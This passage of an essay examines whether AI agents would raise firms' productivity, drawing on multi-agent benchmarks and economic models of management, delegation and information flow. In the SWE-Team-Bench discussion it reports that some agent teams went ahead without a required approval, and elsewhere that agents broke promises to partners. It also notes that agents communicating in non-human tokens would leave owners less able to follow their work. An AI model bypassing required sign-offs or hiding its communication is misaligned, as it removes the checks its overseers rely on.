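Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One can read the news while another reads company filings and a third studies operations, and a lead agent then combines the findings. Making an object in Minecraft is hard to divide because each step depends on the one before. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and made the object. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that all of them could already see.

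Teams also used up their budget on communication. A single agent took about 7 turns on an average task, while teams with both a lead agent and direct discussion took 44. Adding agents tended to worsen results when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. If this held generally, it would weaken Patel's case, because better models would benefit less and less from working in teams.

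The 45% threshold probably isn't a general limit. The study's fixed budget left each member of a team with less computing to think with, whereas a firm can buy more. In the later version of the study, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, Kim and colleagues call the threshold a practical rule, not a universal principle. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 88.8% of a newer set of command-line tasks in its ordinary mode, already far above 45%, and 91.9% in a mode that uses several agents. The second mode had over a quarter fewer failures, although some of the gain may come from extra computing rather than coordination.

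AI agents can do worse at programming when they split the work. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 652 tasks in which each of two agents adds a different feature to the same program. The features are compatible, but the agents usually have to change overlapping code. Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half the rate of a single agent adding both features.

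The agents could message each other instantly, which reduced clashing edits but did not raise the success rate. Some messages were vague or came too late, and agents broke promises and often misunderstood their partner's plans. Each agent was working with a copy of itself, so knowing how a partner thinks is evidently not enough to know what it is doing.

Newer models still have this trouble, but the causes look more fixable. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on requests from several people competing for something scarce. Either one agent served everybody or each person had their own agent. Coordination is harder in the second arrangement than in Patel's firm because the agents serve different people. In one test, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. A single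 Opus 5 agent achieved 64% of the best possible value. A team of Opus 5 agents achieved 30% when they could message each other and 7% when they couldn't.

Communication therefore helped a lot in that test, but it closed less than half the gap. As teams grew from 4 agents to 16, the share of GPT-5.6 Sol agents that did anything fell from 82% to 25%. No agent had taken charge of deciding which jobs mattered most. When the researchers added a lead agent and told it to rank jobs by value, teams serving four or eight people did better than the single agent.

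Another test involved patients who needed urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic. When each patient's facts arrived in one call, a team of GPT-5.6 Sol agents succeeded in 92.8% of cases and a single agent in 96.8%. When the facts were scattered over several calls, the team's success rate fell to 56.9%, while the single agent's stayed at 92.6%. Splitting up the information hurt the team far more than splitting up the work had, which illustrates Shah's point.

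The Opus 5 teams failed differently. In more than half of the scattered cases they missed, the agent handling the patient already had every fact that made the case urgent and still didn't book the appointment. Over the whole clinic test, Opus 5 agents did better without direct messages, though they could still read shared notes and the calendar. Clearer instructions, including a rule against sending urgent patients elsewhere, raised the messaging team's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%. The single agent had reached 84.3%, but the researchers wrote the new instructions for the team, so the comparison may favour the team.

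The latest models have not solved the problem either. In *SWE-Team-Bench* (Wang, Yuan and Jiang, 2026), four or five agents repair a program together, but each holds different files and only some can approve or submit the change. The best of three teams built on leading models, among them GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, fixed 35.2% of the faults. The teams saw only cut-down versions of the programs, which may explain some of the failures. They often completed the approval process, but in at least 63% of the runs where one of these teams completed every required step, the repair was still wrong. When an agent whose sign-off was needed couldn't read its own records, Opus 5.5 teams waited until they ran out of turns, while GPT-6.1 Sol teams usually went ahead without the approval.

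Better models are clearly better teammates, but they improve more in some aspects of teamwork than in others. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) scored 19 models on eight aspects. GPT-6 Astra scored 84 or more on six but only 43 and 16 on the two hardest. GPT-6 Luna, from the same family, scored 20 or less on four.

Large groups of agents have also had at least one major success. Paliskara and colleagues note that one such group produced OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Research of that kind can often be divided into many separate attempts, and a proof gives every agent the same clear test of success, which few business decisions have. On the current evidence, a firm of copies could gain a great deal on work that divides easily into separate parts. On work whose parts depend closely on each other, it would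 often do better to give the whole job to one agent, though that gain from AI would come from avoiding communication.

### Sending internal states instead of words

These teams all communicated in text or through shared records. Patel's copies would have a much wider channel. A model that chooses from 100,000 possible tokens conveys at most about 17 bits of information per token. The internal state behind that token might consist of 5,000 numbers of 16 bits each, or 80,000 bits, although much of that would be redundant. An exact copy could in principle use those numbers directly, because they mean the same thing in both networks.

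Kim and colleagues suggest that sharing internal states could remove the need to put everything into words and might change their results. The experiments with text therefore can't rule out Patel's prediction, but they do show which failures a wider channel could fix. It might help an agent that misunderstands its partner's plan, but it wouldn't help the clinic agent that had all the facts and didn't act on them, or a team in which nobody had decided which jobs came first.

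Specialisation makes direct exchange harder. Patel expects the central model to create smaller, specialised copies of itself. Once two copies differ in size or training, the same pattern of numbers no longer has the same meaning in both, so it has to be translated. The specialists that could learn the most from each other could then be the hardest to connect. The receiving copy also has to work out what matters in the internal state it is sent, so a wider channel can shift the work of condensing information from the sender to the receiver without removing it.

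Patel raises a related doubt in a footnote. Experiments at Meta have let a model reason in internal states instead of words, but he thinks firms may still want to communicate in separate tokens, because a narrow channel makes the sender compress what it knows into an insight, much as good leaders force people to keep things simple. The tokens wouldn't have to be words in any human language, but if they weren't, owners who already know "roughly nothing" would find it even harder to follow what their firm was doing.

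### Why some decisions would stay local

Messages also take time to travel. Light moves through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, and London is about 17,000 kilometres from Sydney, so a question and its answer need at least 0.17 seconds. A car on a motorway travels about five metres in that time, and another 300 metres if the central model then thinks for ten seconds. On Earth, thinking time and queues will usually delay answers more than distance does. A firm that spends $100 billion a year on a central model will keep it busy, so requests will wait as long as they would for an equally busy person.

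A decision should go to the centre when the centre's wider knowledge is worth more than what the firm loses by waiting. A firm can wait an hour to set next year's prices, but it has to stop a robot arm that is about to hit someone immediately. So even if easily available information favours central control, as it can in Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, a firm would leave fast decisions to whoever is on the spot.

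An all-AI firm could do this more easily than a human one. It could put a copy of its best manager in every warehouse, and headquarters wouldn't have to worry that the local manager had different priorities. But suppose two warehouses can both sell the same last pump, and each promises it to a different customer within a tenth of a second. Both copies have the same aims and skill, and both made a sensible decision given what they knew. The firm could prevent the clash by giving one warehouse control of the pump, but then the other would have to ask and wait. It could divide its stock between them in advance, but then the pump would sometimes be in the wrong place. Or it could let both sell freely and occasionally compensate a disappointed customer, which is probably the best choice for cheap pumps.

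## The case for a modest gain: time shares and decisions that still need a person

A firm that buys AI tools may keep its staff and structure and hope that people spend less time on messages and meetings. The gain then depends on how many hours AI saves and what people do with them. It also depends on managers, because some of their work is making decisions that AI may not be able to take over.

### From hours saved to output per hour

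Suppose communication takes up a share s of paid time and AI removes a fraction r of it. The firm can then produce the same output in 1 − sr of the hours, so

rise in output per hour = 1 / (1 − sr) − 1

A trial of Microsoft's Copilot assistant suggests a saving of about two hours in a 40-hour week. That makes sr, the share of working time saved, equal to 0.05 and raises output per hour by about 5.3%. If people spent half their time communicating and AI halved that time, output per hour would rise by 33%.

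The formula assumes that people use the freed time as productively as the rest of the week. If they spend one of the two hours on messages that achieve nothing, the gain falls to about 2.6%.

The gain could also be zero. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, points out that a programmer who writes code twice as fast still has to wait for colleagues to review it. Similarly, saving an engineer an hour on email adds nothing to output if their project can't proceed until a test result comes back.

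### How much of the week people spend communicating

The best measurements come from software logs. Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, studied 7,137 workers at 66 large firms. Before anyone in the trial received Copilot, the average worker spent 11.65 hours a week on email and 5.22 hours in Microsoft Teams meetings, a total of about 17 hours, or 42% of a 40-hour week.

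The true total could be lower. The logs count any gap of less than 15 minutes between messages as email time, even if the worker did something else in the gap. People may also read email during meetings, and that time would be counted twice. In *Studying Preferences and Concerns about Information Disclosure in Email Notifications* (2018), participants had about 14 meetings a week and received email during 53% of them. If every hour in a meeting were also an hour of email, the total would be 11.65 hours, or 29% of the week.

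It could also be higher, because the 17 hours leave out phone calls, chat messages and in-person conversations. *Rhythm of Work* (2023), which analysed online meetings among 211,000 people at one company, acknowledges that its count is too low because it misses other meetings. Using calendars to count meetings would not solve the problem, since employees told the researchers they planned to skip many of the meetings on them.

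Companies that sell office software also publish surveys in which workers estimate their own hours, but these are weaker evidence because the seller benefits from a large number and people judge their own time badly. Imas describes a 2025 experiment by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, in which 16 experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. Three of the Copilot trial's four authors work for Microsoft, so they have an interest too, but their figures don't depend on anyone's memory.

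### From office workers to the whole economy

The workers in the trial were heavy users of Microsoft Office. Nurses, drivers and builders spend far less of their day on email, so a gain for office workers has to be scaled down to estimate the gain for the whole economy. A reasonable way to do that is to multiply it by office workers' share of all wages, since pay is a rough guide to how much people produce. The table uses a share of 40%, which is a guess.

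| Hours saved per week, out of 40 | Gain for these workers | Gain for the economy | Equivalent in years of growth at 2.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.3% | 2.1% | 1 |
| 5 | 14% | 6% | 2.5 |
| 10 | 33% | 13% | 6 |
| 17 (all measured email and meetings) | 74% | 30% | 12 |

The last column uses the recent American growth rate. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that output per hour in US business outside farming grew by 2.2% a year from late 2019 to late 2025, compared with 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019. The agency's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reports growth of 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026.

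Saving two hours a week would therefore be worth about one ordinary year of growth, and the economy would get it only once. If firms took ten years to adopt the tools, growth would be about 0.2 percentage points a year higher during that time. Nobody could distinguish that from normal variation in the national statistics. Saving ten hours a week would add about 1.3 points a year, which would be clearly visible, but AI would have to eliminate well over half of the measured time spent on email and meetings.

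Executives expect something closer to the smaller figure. Imas summarises a survey, published in early 2026, of nearly 6,000 of them in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. More than 80% of firms reported that AI had not affected their employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives predicted that AI of every kind would raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. They may be wrong, because AI has improved a great deal since they answered.

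### What the sum leaves out

Counting the hours spent on email and meetings misses other gains, the biggest of which may be faster decisions. In the earlier example of engineers held up by four approvals, that count would include the managers' two hours of work but not the engineers' 320 hours of waiting.

It also leaves out errors caused by misunderstandings. Suppose 5% of a firm's work is redoing things because somebody misunderstood a request, and AI halves that. Output per hour would rise by about 2.6%, half as much as from the two hours saved on email, even if nobody spent less time communicating.

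Some work doesn't happen because coordinating it would take too much effort. Farach gives the example of a newsroom that could start podcasts, newsletters and interactive graphics if it were easier to organise the people who make them. A count of hours worked leaves out such projects because they don't exist yet.

The simple sum also leaves out things that would lower the gain, such as the time people spend checking AI summaries and the mistakes they make when a summary is wrong. On balance, the sum is probably too low for firms where people spend a lot of time waiting for each other. But faster decisions and new projects both need managers' attention, so the size of these extra gains depends on how much more managers can handle with AI.

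### Why a manager can help only so many people

The economist Luis Garicano proposed in 2000 that hierarchies exist to reduce how much knowledge workers need to acquire. Training everyone to solve every problem would be wasteful, so workers learn to handle the common ones and pass the rest up to someone who knows more. Junior lawyers, for example, don't all need a partner's knowledge if they can ask a partner about the hard cases.

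The number of workers a manager can support then depends on how often they ask and how long each answer takes:

span = 1 / (h × share of problems passed up)

Here h is the manager's time per problem divided by the time a worker spends on one. If h is 0.2 and workers pass up half their problems, a manager can support 10 workers. An AI assistant that halved the manager's time per problem by preparing each question well would double that number to 20. An assistant that helped workers solve more problems themselves, so that they passed up only a quarter, would also double it.

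When it is easier to ask for help, firms rely more on managers, but when knowledge is easier to get, workers can decide more on their own. Farach cites a 2014 study by Bloom and colleagues, which found that earlier information technology moved decisions down the hierarchy while communication technology moved them up. AI assistants make both asking and getting knowledge easier, so the model doesn't predict which way decisions will move.

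The doubling also assumes that the firm keeps hiring the same kind of worker. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of Garicano's model in which more knowledgeable workers cost more and the firm chooses how much knowledge to pay for. If managers can answer questions in half the time, the firm can save money by hiring workers who know less and ask more. In the example, workers then take three-quarters of their problems to managers instead of half, and the span rises from 10 to about 13 instead of 20.

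The firm does better by accepting the smaller span. The numbers in this example imply that a manager who can solve everything earns 25% more than a person with no special knowledge. Hiring less knowledgeable workers would cut the wage bill by 6.6%, compared with 5.3% if the firm kept the same workers. But output per hour would rise by only 2.3%, compared with 4.8%, because less knowledgeable workers need more managers.

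### A floor under the cost of coordination

In Garicano's formula, the span grows without limit as h approaches zero. Farach's model, in its September 2026 version, adds a limit by dividing the time a manager spends on each subordinate into routine coordination, which AI can reduce, and decisions that a person still has to make. The second part is the cost floor, the coordination cost that remains however good the AI becomes.

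The decisions Farach has in mind come at forks, where work could go in very different directions and nobody can cheaply try the alternatives first. AI can draft a newsroom's routine briefs, for example, but an editor still has to decide whether to publish a contested story. If c₀ is the share of a manager's time that each subordinate takes up before AI, and f is the floor, the cost per subordinate becomes

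c = f + (c₀ − f) / (1 + γK)

where K is the amount of AI the firm uses for coordination and γ is how effective it is. The span is 1/c, so as AI improves, the span approaches 1/f and stops there.

The table uses the example of a manager who works 40 hours a week and spends five hours on each of eight subordinates. It compares a case in which AI could do all five hours of work per subordinate with one in which two of those hours go to decisions that a person must make.

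| Routine time left after AI | Span if all five hours are routine | Span if two hours are decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8 | 8 |
| 50% | 16 | 11 |
| 25% | 32 | 15 |
| 10% | 80 | 17 |
| 0% | No limit | 20 |

With the floor, most of the gain comes early. Halving the routine work lets the manager take on three more people, but cutting it from 10% to nothing adds only another three. By the layer formula, a firm with 4,096 front-line workers would go from four layers to three. It would never reach two, because that would require a span of 64, leaving the manager about 37 minutes a week for each subordinate, including decisions.

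Farach also works out what cheaper coordination would do for a team that stays the same size. If a team of n people has a coordination cost of c per person, then

effective labour = the team's labour / (1 + cn)

and output rises with effective labour raised to a power below 1, because the team still has only one manager. Suppose cn is 1 at the start, so that coordination wastes half the team's labour, and the power is 0.6. Halving c raises effective labour by a third and output by about 19%. Removing c entirely doubles effective labour and raises output by about 52%. Farach's own simulations use a power of 0.65, which would make the two gains 21% and 57%.

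For the manager above, who can cut the time spent on each subordinate from five hours to two but no further, the gain would be limited to about 24%, less than half of what perfect coordination could achieve.

These figures are illustrations, not estimates, and they depend heavily on how much labour coordination wastes to begin with. Nobody has shown that it wastes half of a typical team's labour. If it wasted 29%, the lower of the two figures for email and meetings, halving that waste would raise output by about 10% and removing it would raise output by about 23%. Time spent on email isn't the same as labour lost to coordination, but the comparison suggests that 19% and 52% are on the high side.

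Nobody has measured the floor either. Farach writes that the model's floors are "imposed, not measured", and proposes testing for one by recording how long managers spend reviewing decisions for each subordinate and checking whether that time persists as AI takes over the routine work.

The test matters because the limit depends on decisions taking more of a manager's time with each person added to the team, and some decisions don't. If a manager spends one day a week deciding which products to develop, that takes a day whether the team has 8 people or 80. In Farach's model, a fixed block of time makes every span smaller, but the span can still grow as routine work takes less time. Firms could check their own records to find out whether a sales manager with 80 people would face ten times as many difficult customers as one with eight.

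A firm can also get around the limit by employing more managers, so the floor is an expense that becomes a barrier only when good managers are scarce. In one of Farach's simulations, 20 managers must each spend at least 12% of their time on each subordinate, so together they can supervise at most about 167 people, although the firm has enough useful work for 200. If AI then made podcasts and newsletters worth producing, the newsroom would have more ideas it could not staff.

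### Why spans may narrow before they widen

Xu and colleagues argue that generative AI could at first reduce the number of workers per manager, though that number would eventually rise. They reach this conclusion for all four uses they consider: doing workers' easiest tasks, helping workers with harder ones, answering workers' questions in place of a manager, and helping the manager answer faster.

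The reason is easiest to see when AI helps experts answer faster. The table applies the paper's formulas to invented numbers, with the same wages as before. The firm's workers initially solve 80% of problems themselves. The time per question includes correcting the AI's mistakes.

| Expert's time per question | Problems workers solve themselves | Workers per expert | Wage bill (first row = 100) | Output per hour (first row = 100) |
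|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 80% | 15.6 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.24 | 60% | 10.4 | 98 | 97 |
| 0.20 | 50% | 10.0 | 96 | 97 |
| 0.10 | 25% | 13.3 | 89 | 99 |
| 0.05 | 12.5% | 22.9 | 85 | 102 |

When AI cuts the time an expert spends on each question by a quarter, the firm switches to cheaper workers who ask twice as many questions, so it needs 50% more experts. The time saved outweighs the extra questions only after the time per question has fallen much further.

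The last two columns matter for productivity. The wage bill falls at every step, so the firm is always better off. But output per hour falls at first and barely recovers, because the firm is replacing expensive hours with a larger number of cheaper ones. A country full of such firms could benefit from AI without any rise in its output per hour. This is a result of the model and may not happen in practice, since firms can't replace their staff every time the software improves.

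When AI does workers' tasks itself, the span narrows for a different reason. The AI handles the easy problems, so the firm needs fewer workers, but just as many hard problems still reach the experts. The AI also makes mistakes that look like correct answers, so workers have to check everything it does, and they can only check what they understand. The firm therefore hires fewer but more knowledgeable workers. As the AI improves, those workers send fewer problems to the experts and the span widens again. In the extreme case, where AI is very capable and reliable, everyone knows enough to work without an expert and the hierarchy disappears, much as Dorsey hopes.

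The paper advises firms to wait before removing managers, because those that remove them early may have nobody with time for the difficult cases. Block, by contrast, removed managers early.

The evidence so far is inconclusive. Xu and colleagues cite research by Hosseini and Lichtinger, who found that firms adopting generative AI reduced junior employment by roughly 9–10% within six quarters, while senior employment hardly changed. That would leave fewer juniors for each senior, as the model predicts. But Farach cites a study by Ewens and Giroud of more than 3,100 American public companies, in which firms removed layers of management after adopting AI. Both could be true if firms cut juniors and middle managers but kept their experts. Neither result shows how much time experts spend answering questions, which the model depends on.

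Another assumption in the model is that people check every piece of work the AI does. That made sense when the tools were often wrong, but a firm could save a lot of expert time by checking only a sample of the work, or only the cases where a mistake would be expensive.

### Replacing judgement with trials

An optimist can accept that decisions limit what a manager can do and still expect AI to loosen that limit. Many decisions need judgement only because trying every option would take too long. Suppose a software team is divided between two designs. Today a manager listens to both sides and picks one. If AI agents could build and test both designs overnight, the manager could compare the results in the morning. Farach agrees that inexpensive trials can replace judgement with computation, and excludes such decisions from the floor. A decision belongs in the floor only if trying the options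 would be irreversible, too expensive or too slow.

This could make a large difference. In the example of a manager who spends two hours a week on decisions for each subordinate, replacing half of those decisions with trials would lower the floor to one hour and raise the maximum span from 20 to 40. If the manager needs a quarter of an hour per subordinate to read the results, the maximum would be 32. Somebody also has to decide what counts as a better result. A test can show that one design is faster and the other is easier to maintain, but not whether the firm should care more about speed or ease of maintenance.

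A benchmark by Pan and colleagues (2026), which Farach discusses, suggests where AI judgement is weak. The researchers asked AI models to choose a direction at decision points in software and research projects. On average, the models chose correctly 62.3% of the time when the deciding evidence was already available, but only 21.0% of the time when it appeared after much more work. Trials are most useful in the second case, because they produce the missing evidence.

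Advice drawn from earlier runs of the same tasks also helped, raising the AI's success rate on 41 tasks from 14.6% to 33.7%. A firm that kept good records of what it had tried could give its AI similar advice, although few business decisions repeat so exactly.

The benchmark can't show that people would have chosen better, because it doesn't report how accurate people were before they knew the outcomes. If people are no more accurate than the AI, the firm gains little from their judgement and might keep them in charge mainly so that somebody is accountable for the result. Farach lists accountability as one possible source of the floor. Better AI wouldn't remove that part of the floor, but a change in the law or the firm's rules could.

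Trials work best in software, where people can copy a project at almost no cost and undo mistakes. GM could have fitted a stronger ignition switch to a few Cobalts and learned fairly quickly whether they still stalled. But announcing a recall immediately costs money and damages the company's reputation, so somebody at GM would still have had to decide whether to order one.

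## The case for a small gain: what does not travel up the firm

A sceptic can accept that AI will save office workers a couple of hours a week and still doubt the larger gains from faster and better decisions. On this view, senior managers rarely lacked information because messages were slow. GM had email, telephones and databases throughout the decade it took to recall the Cobalt. Front-line workers may know things they can't put into words, don't realise are important, or would rather their bosses didn't find out, and faster messaging does little to change that.

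### Hayek and the person on the spot

Hayek made the classic version of this argument in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). As Brynjolfsson and Hitzig recount, he was mainly answering the economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner, who had argued that a planning board with enough information could direct an entire economy. Hayek thought the board could never have enough, because the facts it would need are held by thousands of people and many are out of date within days. Somebody at a port knows that a ship is about to sail half empty, for example, and somebody in a factory knows that a machine is idle.

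Hayek also distrusted the figures that a central office would collect instead. To produce them, the office has to add together things that differ in location, quality and condition, and decisions often depend on those differences. A company that knows it has 400 pumps in stock may still not know whether it can supply a customer who needs one in Leeds this afternoon. He concluded that the person on the spot should decide, using market prices to learn what they need to know about the rest of the economy.

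AI weakens the point about statistics, because a language model can read a million notes about half-empty ships and pass the right one to somebody with cargo to send, without first reducing them to totals. But it can't pass on a fact that nobody has written down, and people don't record most of what they know because they have no reason to think anyone will need it.

Tacit knowledge is even harder to collect, because its holder can't write it down even when a manager asks. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". An experienced machinist may hear that a cutting tool is about to break without being able to say what has changed in the sound. The machinist's daily reports to an AI assistant would contain very little of this knowledge.

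### Moving local knowledge to the centre

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig reply that AI can pick up tacit knowledge without anyone explaining it, by learning from records of what skilled people do. In the machinist's case, a program could compare recordings of the machine with the times when tools broke. Their paper cites systems that learn from transcripts of experts at work and from tracking where experts look. Other systems find patterns that no person could list, such as signs of fraud. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig suggest that even a shopkeeper's feel for local customers may now be worth less than Walmart's sales data.

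The reply works well for events that happen often. A workshop may break several tools a week, which gives a program plenty of examples. But a salesperson who senses that a large customer is about to leave may have seen this happen three times in a career, and probably nobody recorded the signs.

Headquarters must also be able to use what it receives. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite an estimate that conscious reasoning handles as little as 60 bits of information a second, and they expect AI to relax this limit. They write K for the number of local units that headquarters can process at once, and ask how large K must be before headquarters should own the units.

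Ownership matters in their model because it affects how much effort managers make. Suppose the units are cafés, and each manager can work to learn what the neighbourhood likes to eat. No contract can specify that work in advance, so managers do it only if they expect a share of what it earns. A manager who owns her café could leave and run it alone, which puts her in a strong position to bargain over the proceeds. If headquarters owns the café, she would leave with nothing, so she has less reason to make the effort.

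Two numbers describe the cafés:

- The coordination multiplier is the factor by which a manager's extra effort becomes more valuable when headquarters directs several units together instead of one.
- Local autonomy is the share of the value of that effort that the manager could achieve without headquarters. It is 0 if the café is worthless without the chain and 1 if the chain adds nothing.

As long as local knowledge stays in the managers' heads, the model favours letting them own the cafés, because headquarters can't make use of a café without knowing how to run it. This is Hayek's conclusion in a different form. Once AI makes the knowledge transferable, central ownership creates more value if

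coordination multiplier > (N / K) × (1 + autonomy × (N + 1) / (N − 1))

where N is the number of units. The formula comes from adding up the managers' incentives. With 10 units, the model's rule for dividing the proceeds gives each manager about 0.41 of what her effort adds in partnership with headquarters. A manager who owns her café also gets half of what the effort would add without headquarters. At an autonomy of 0.2, that makes 0.41 + 0.10 = 0.51 for each manager, or 5.1 for all ten.

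Under central ownership, only managers of units that headquarters can process receive the partnership share, although the multiplier increases it. If K is 2, their incentives total 0.82 times the multiplier, which exceeds 5.1 only if the multiplier is above about 6.2. If K is 10, the total is 4.1 times the multiplier, so the multiplier only has to be above about 1.24.

| Units headquarters can process, out of 10 | Multiplier needed at autonomy 0.2 | Multiplier needed at autonomy 0.8 |
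|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.4 | 19.8 |
| 2 | 6.2 | 9.9 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 1.24 | 1.98 |

Few businesses could make a manager's effort six times as valuable just by coordinating it, but many could plausibly make it 25% more valuable. The model therefore predicts that AI will lead to larger firms with less freedom for local managers.

However, the high thresholds assume that headquarters buys all ten cafés even when K is 2 and it can benefit from coordinating only two of them. A sensible headquarters would buy only those two, and by the same arithmetic the multiplier would then have to exceed only about 1.24. On that reading, AI increases the number of units worth owning centrally, which is a smaller change than the fall from 6.2 to 1.24 suggests.

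The condition also compares forms of ownership and doesn't estimate productivity, so a chain that passes the threshold might gain a great deal from central ownership or almost nothing. Central ownership can be better even for a chain that fails the condition, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. The multiplier is an assumption about how much coordination is worth, which is what sceptics and optimists disagree about.

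### Knowledge that starts at headquarters

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published comment on the paper, Goldfarb objects that tacit knowledge is often at headquarters. In a franchise, the head office knows about marketing and supply chains, while a manual already sets out many of the local decisions. AI could give a restaurant owner the demand forecasts and stock planning that once required a large company, and the owner might then leave the chain.

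Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge could flow outwards in this way, but they think the centre keeps its advantage where units depend heavily on each other. Goldfarb answers that coordination doesn't require common ownership. Amazon's marketplace and Shopify supply payments, logistics and analysis to millions of small sellers, who still make their own business decisions.

If Goldfarb is right, AI could raise productivity without much information travelling up the firm. The restaurant owner already knows the neighbourhood, and it may be easier to bring head-office skills to her than to bring her knowledge to head office. That gain would come from cheaper expertise, so it would not support the idea that slow internal communication was holding firms back.

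Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also describe limits to their argument. AI learns rare cases much less well than common ones, and they note that radiologists keep an advantage in the unusual cases where mistakes can be most dangerous. People are still better at some kinds of perception, such as reading a face or a tone of voice. The law may require a doctor or pilot to decide, and privacy rules may stop a firm from pooling its data. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect the limits on rare cases and perception to shrink as AI improves. Rare cases may be the hardest limit to overcome, because a firm that makes a new part has no history of how that part fails.

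### Reports from people with a stake in the answer

The argument so far has assumed that people will share what they know if they can. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, 1982) works out what happens when an informed person has goals that differ slightly from the decision-maker's.

Suppose a plant manager knows how serious a fault is on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. Headquarters wants its response to match the fault, so 0.60 for a fault of 0.60. The manager prefers a slightly weaker response, perhaps because repairs disrupt the plant. The gap between their preferred responses is the manager's bias. Each side's loss rises with the square of the distance between the actual response and the one it prefers. The manager can say anything without penalty, and headquarters can't check it.

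If headquarters believed exact numbers, a manager with a bias of 0.05 would report a fault of 0.60 as 0.55. Headquarters would learn to add 0.05, the manager would subtract more, and the numbers would soon mean nothing. Broad categories can survive, because a false report would then move the response too far. At this bias the manager can credibly use at most three:

| Report | Faults covered | Response from headquarters |
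|---|---|---|
| Minor | 0 to 0.53 | 0.27 |
| Moderate | 0.53 to 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Severe | 0.87 to 1 | 0.93 |

With a fault of 0.60, the manager would like a response of 0.55. Reporting the fault as moderate brings a response of 0.70, which is 0.15 too strong, but reporting it as minor would bring 0.27, which is 0.28 too weak, so the manager tells the truth. However, headquarters can't distinguish a fault of 0.50 from a trivial one, because managers report both as minor. Over half of all faults are reported that way.

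The largest possible number of categories, n, is the largest whole number for which

2n(n − 1) × bias < 1

At a bias of 0.05, three categories give 0.6 and four give 1.2. The result must be below 1, so the manager can use at most three categories. At a bias of 0.25, even two categories give exactly 1, which is too high. At that bias or above, the manager's reports contain no information, and headquarters can only respond to every fault as if it were average.

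The formula doesn't include the speed of the report, so a plant manager who sends the word "minor" in one second conveys no more than one who sends it by post. Using an AI assistant to polish the wording or translate it perfectly makes no difference either.

Headquarters could do better by letting the manager decide. At a bias of 0.05, every response would then be 0.05 too weak, whereas the typical error with three categories is about 0.13. Wouter Dessein showed in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) that delegation tends to be better when the bias is small compared with how much headquarters doesn't know. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's case for central control is therefore weaker when managers have to volunteer the knowledge than when a machine can collect it.

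A firm can also reduce the bias. If a plant loses part of its bonus whenever it reports a fault, its manager has a reason to play faults down, which the firm can weaken by changing the bonus. Cutting the bias from 0.05 to 0.01 would raise the limit from three categories to seven. That might improve the information reaching senior managers more than a new communication tool would, and firms could have done it at any time in the past century.

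### Reading the records instead of asking

AI could avoid this problem by reading records people made for other reasons. People who log a repair or make a payment aren't reporting to headquarters, so they may have no motive to distort the record. This is why Dorsey and Botha treat Block's recorded work as so important.

Easier checking could help even when people do report to headquarters. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in separate papers in 1981, analysed claims that the listener can verify. Suppose headquarters knows that five plants have test results, and each plant may show its result or keep quiet. The plant with the best result shows it. Headquarters then assumes that the silent plants did worse, so the next best shows its result to avoid being grouped with them. This continues down to the worst plant, so none can hide a poor result by keeping quiet. If AI made it easy to check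 a manager's claims against the firm's own data, more reports would work like this and fewer would work as Crawford and Sobel describe.

The argument fails if headquarters can't tell whether evidence exists. A plant manager can say that nobody has run the test, and may make sure that nobody does. Once staff know that an AI system reads their records, they also have the same reasons to slant those records as to slant a report.

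A 2008 GM training presentation, which US regulators published in 2014, told employees to avoid dozens of words in writing, including "defect", "dangerous" and "safety". It suggested replacing "defect" with "does not perform to design". GM was worried about lawyers and journalists, but the effect on the record would be similar if employees chose their words carefully because AI was processing them. A language model can easily learn that the phrase means a defect. But if engineers use it for both a rattling cup holder and a stalling engine, the model needs other information to tell the two apart.

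Observation can also change the work itself. In *The Transparency Paradox*, Ethan Bernstein (2012) studied a very large mobile phone factory in China, where managers could see across the open production floor. He placed observers on the lines as ordinary workers. Their colleagues taught them quicker ways of doing the job and how to hide these methods when managers came by. The improvements broke the official procedure, and the workers found it easier to hide them than to explain them.

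Bernstein then tested the effect of privacy by hanging curtains around some of the lines. Output there rose by 10–15%. Behind the curtains, workers could try things out, swap jobs and solve problems together without performing for people outside. Managers could no longer see how the work was done, but they could still count the phones that came off the line.

This is strong evidence that watching people can reduce output, because it comes from an experiment and measures output directly. It is weaker evidence about AI in offices, because factory work is repetitive, the watchers were human, and the managers enforced fixed procedures. Workers might hide less from a system that helped them and never reported them to anyone.

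The possible loss is still large compared with the gain from the time AI saves. If adding privacy raised output by 10–15%, removing it would lower output by about 9–13%. An AI system that caused even half that loss in an office would roughly cancel the 5.3% gain from saving two hours a week.

A firm could try to keep both benefits by letting an AI assistant share a team's notes within the team and pass only results to senior managers. The team would keep its privacy, but headquarters wouldn't learn its quicker methods, and other teams would have to discover them for themselves. A firm that wants to learn those methods has to convince workers that revealing one won't bring a reprimand or a higher target.

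### Picking out the fact that matters

Even if staff write everything down honestly, someone or something still has to notice which facts are important. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI progress, has tested current models on its own employees' work, some of which requires this kind of judgement.

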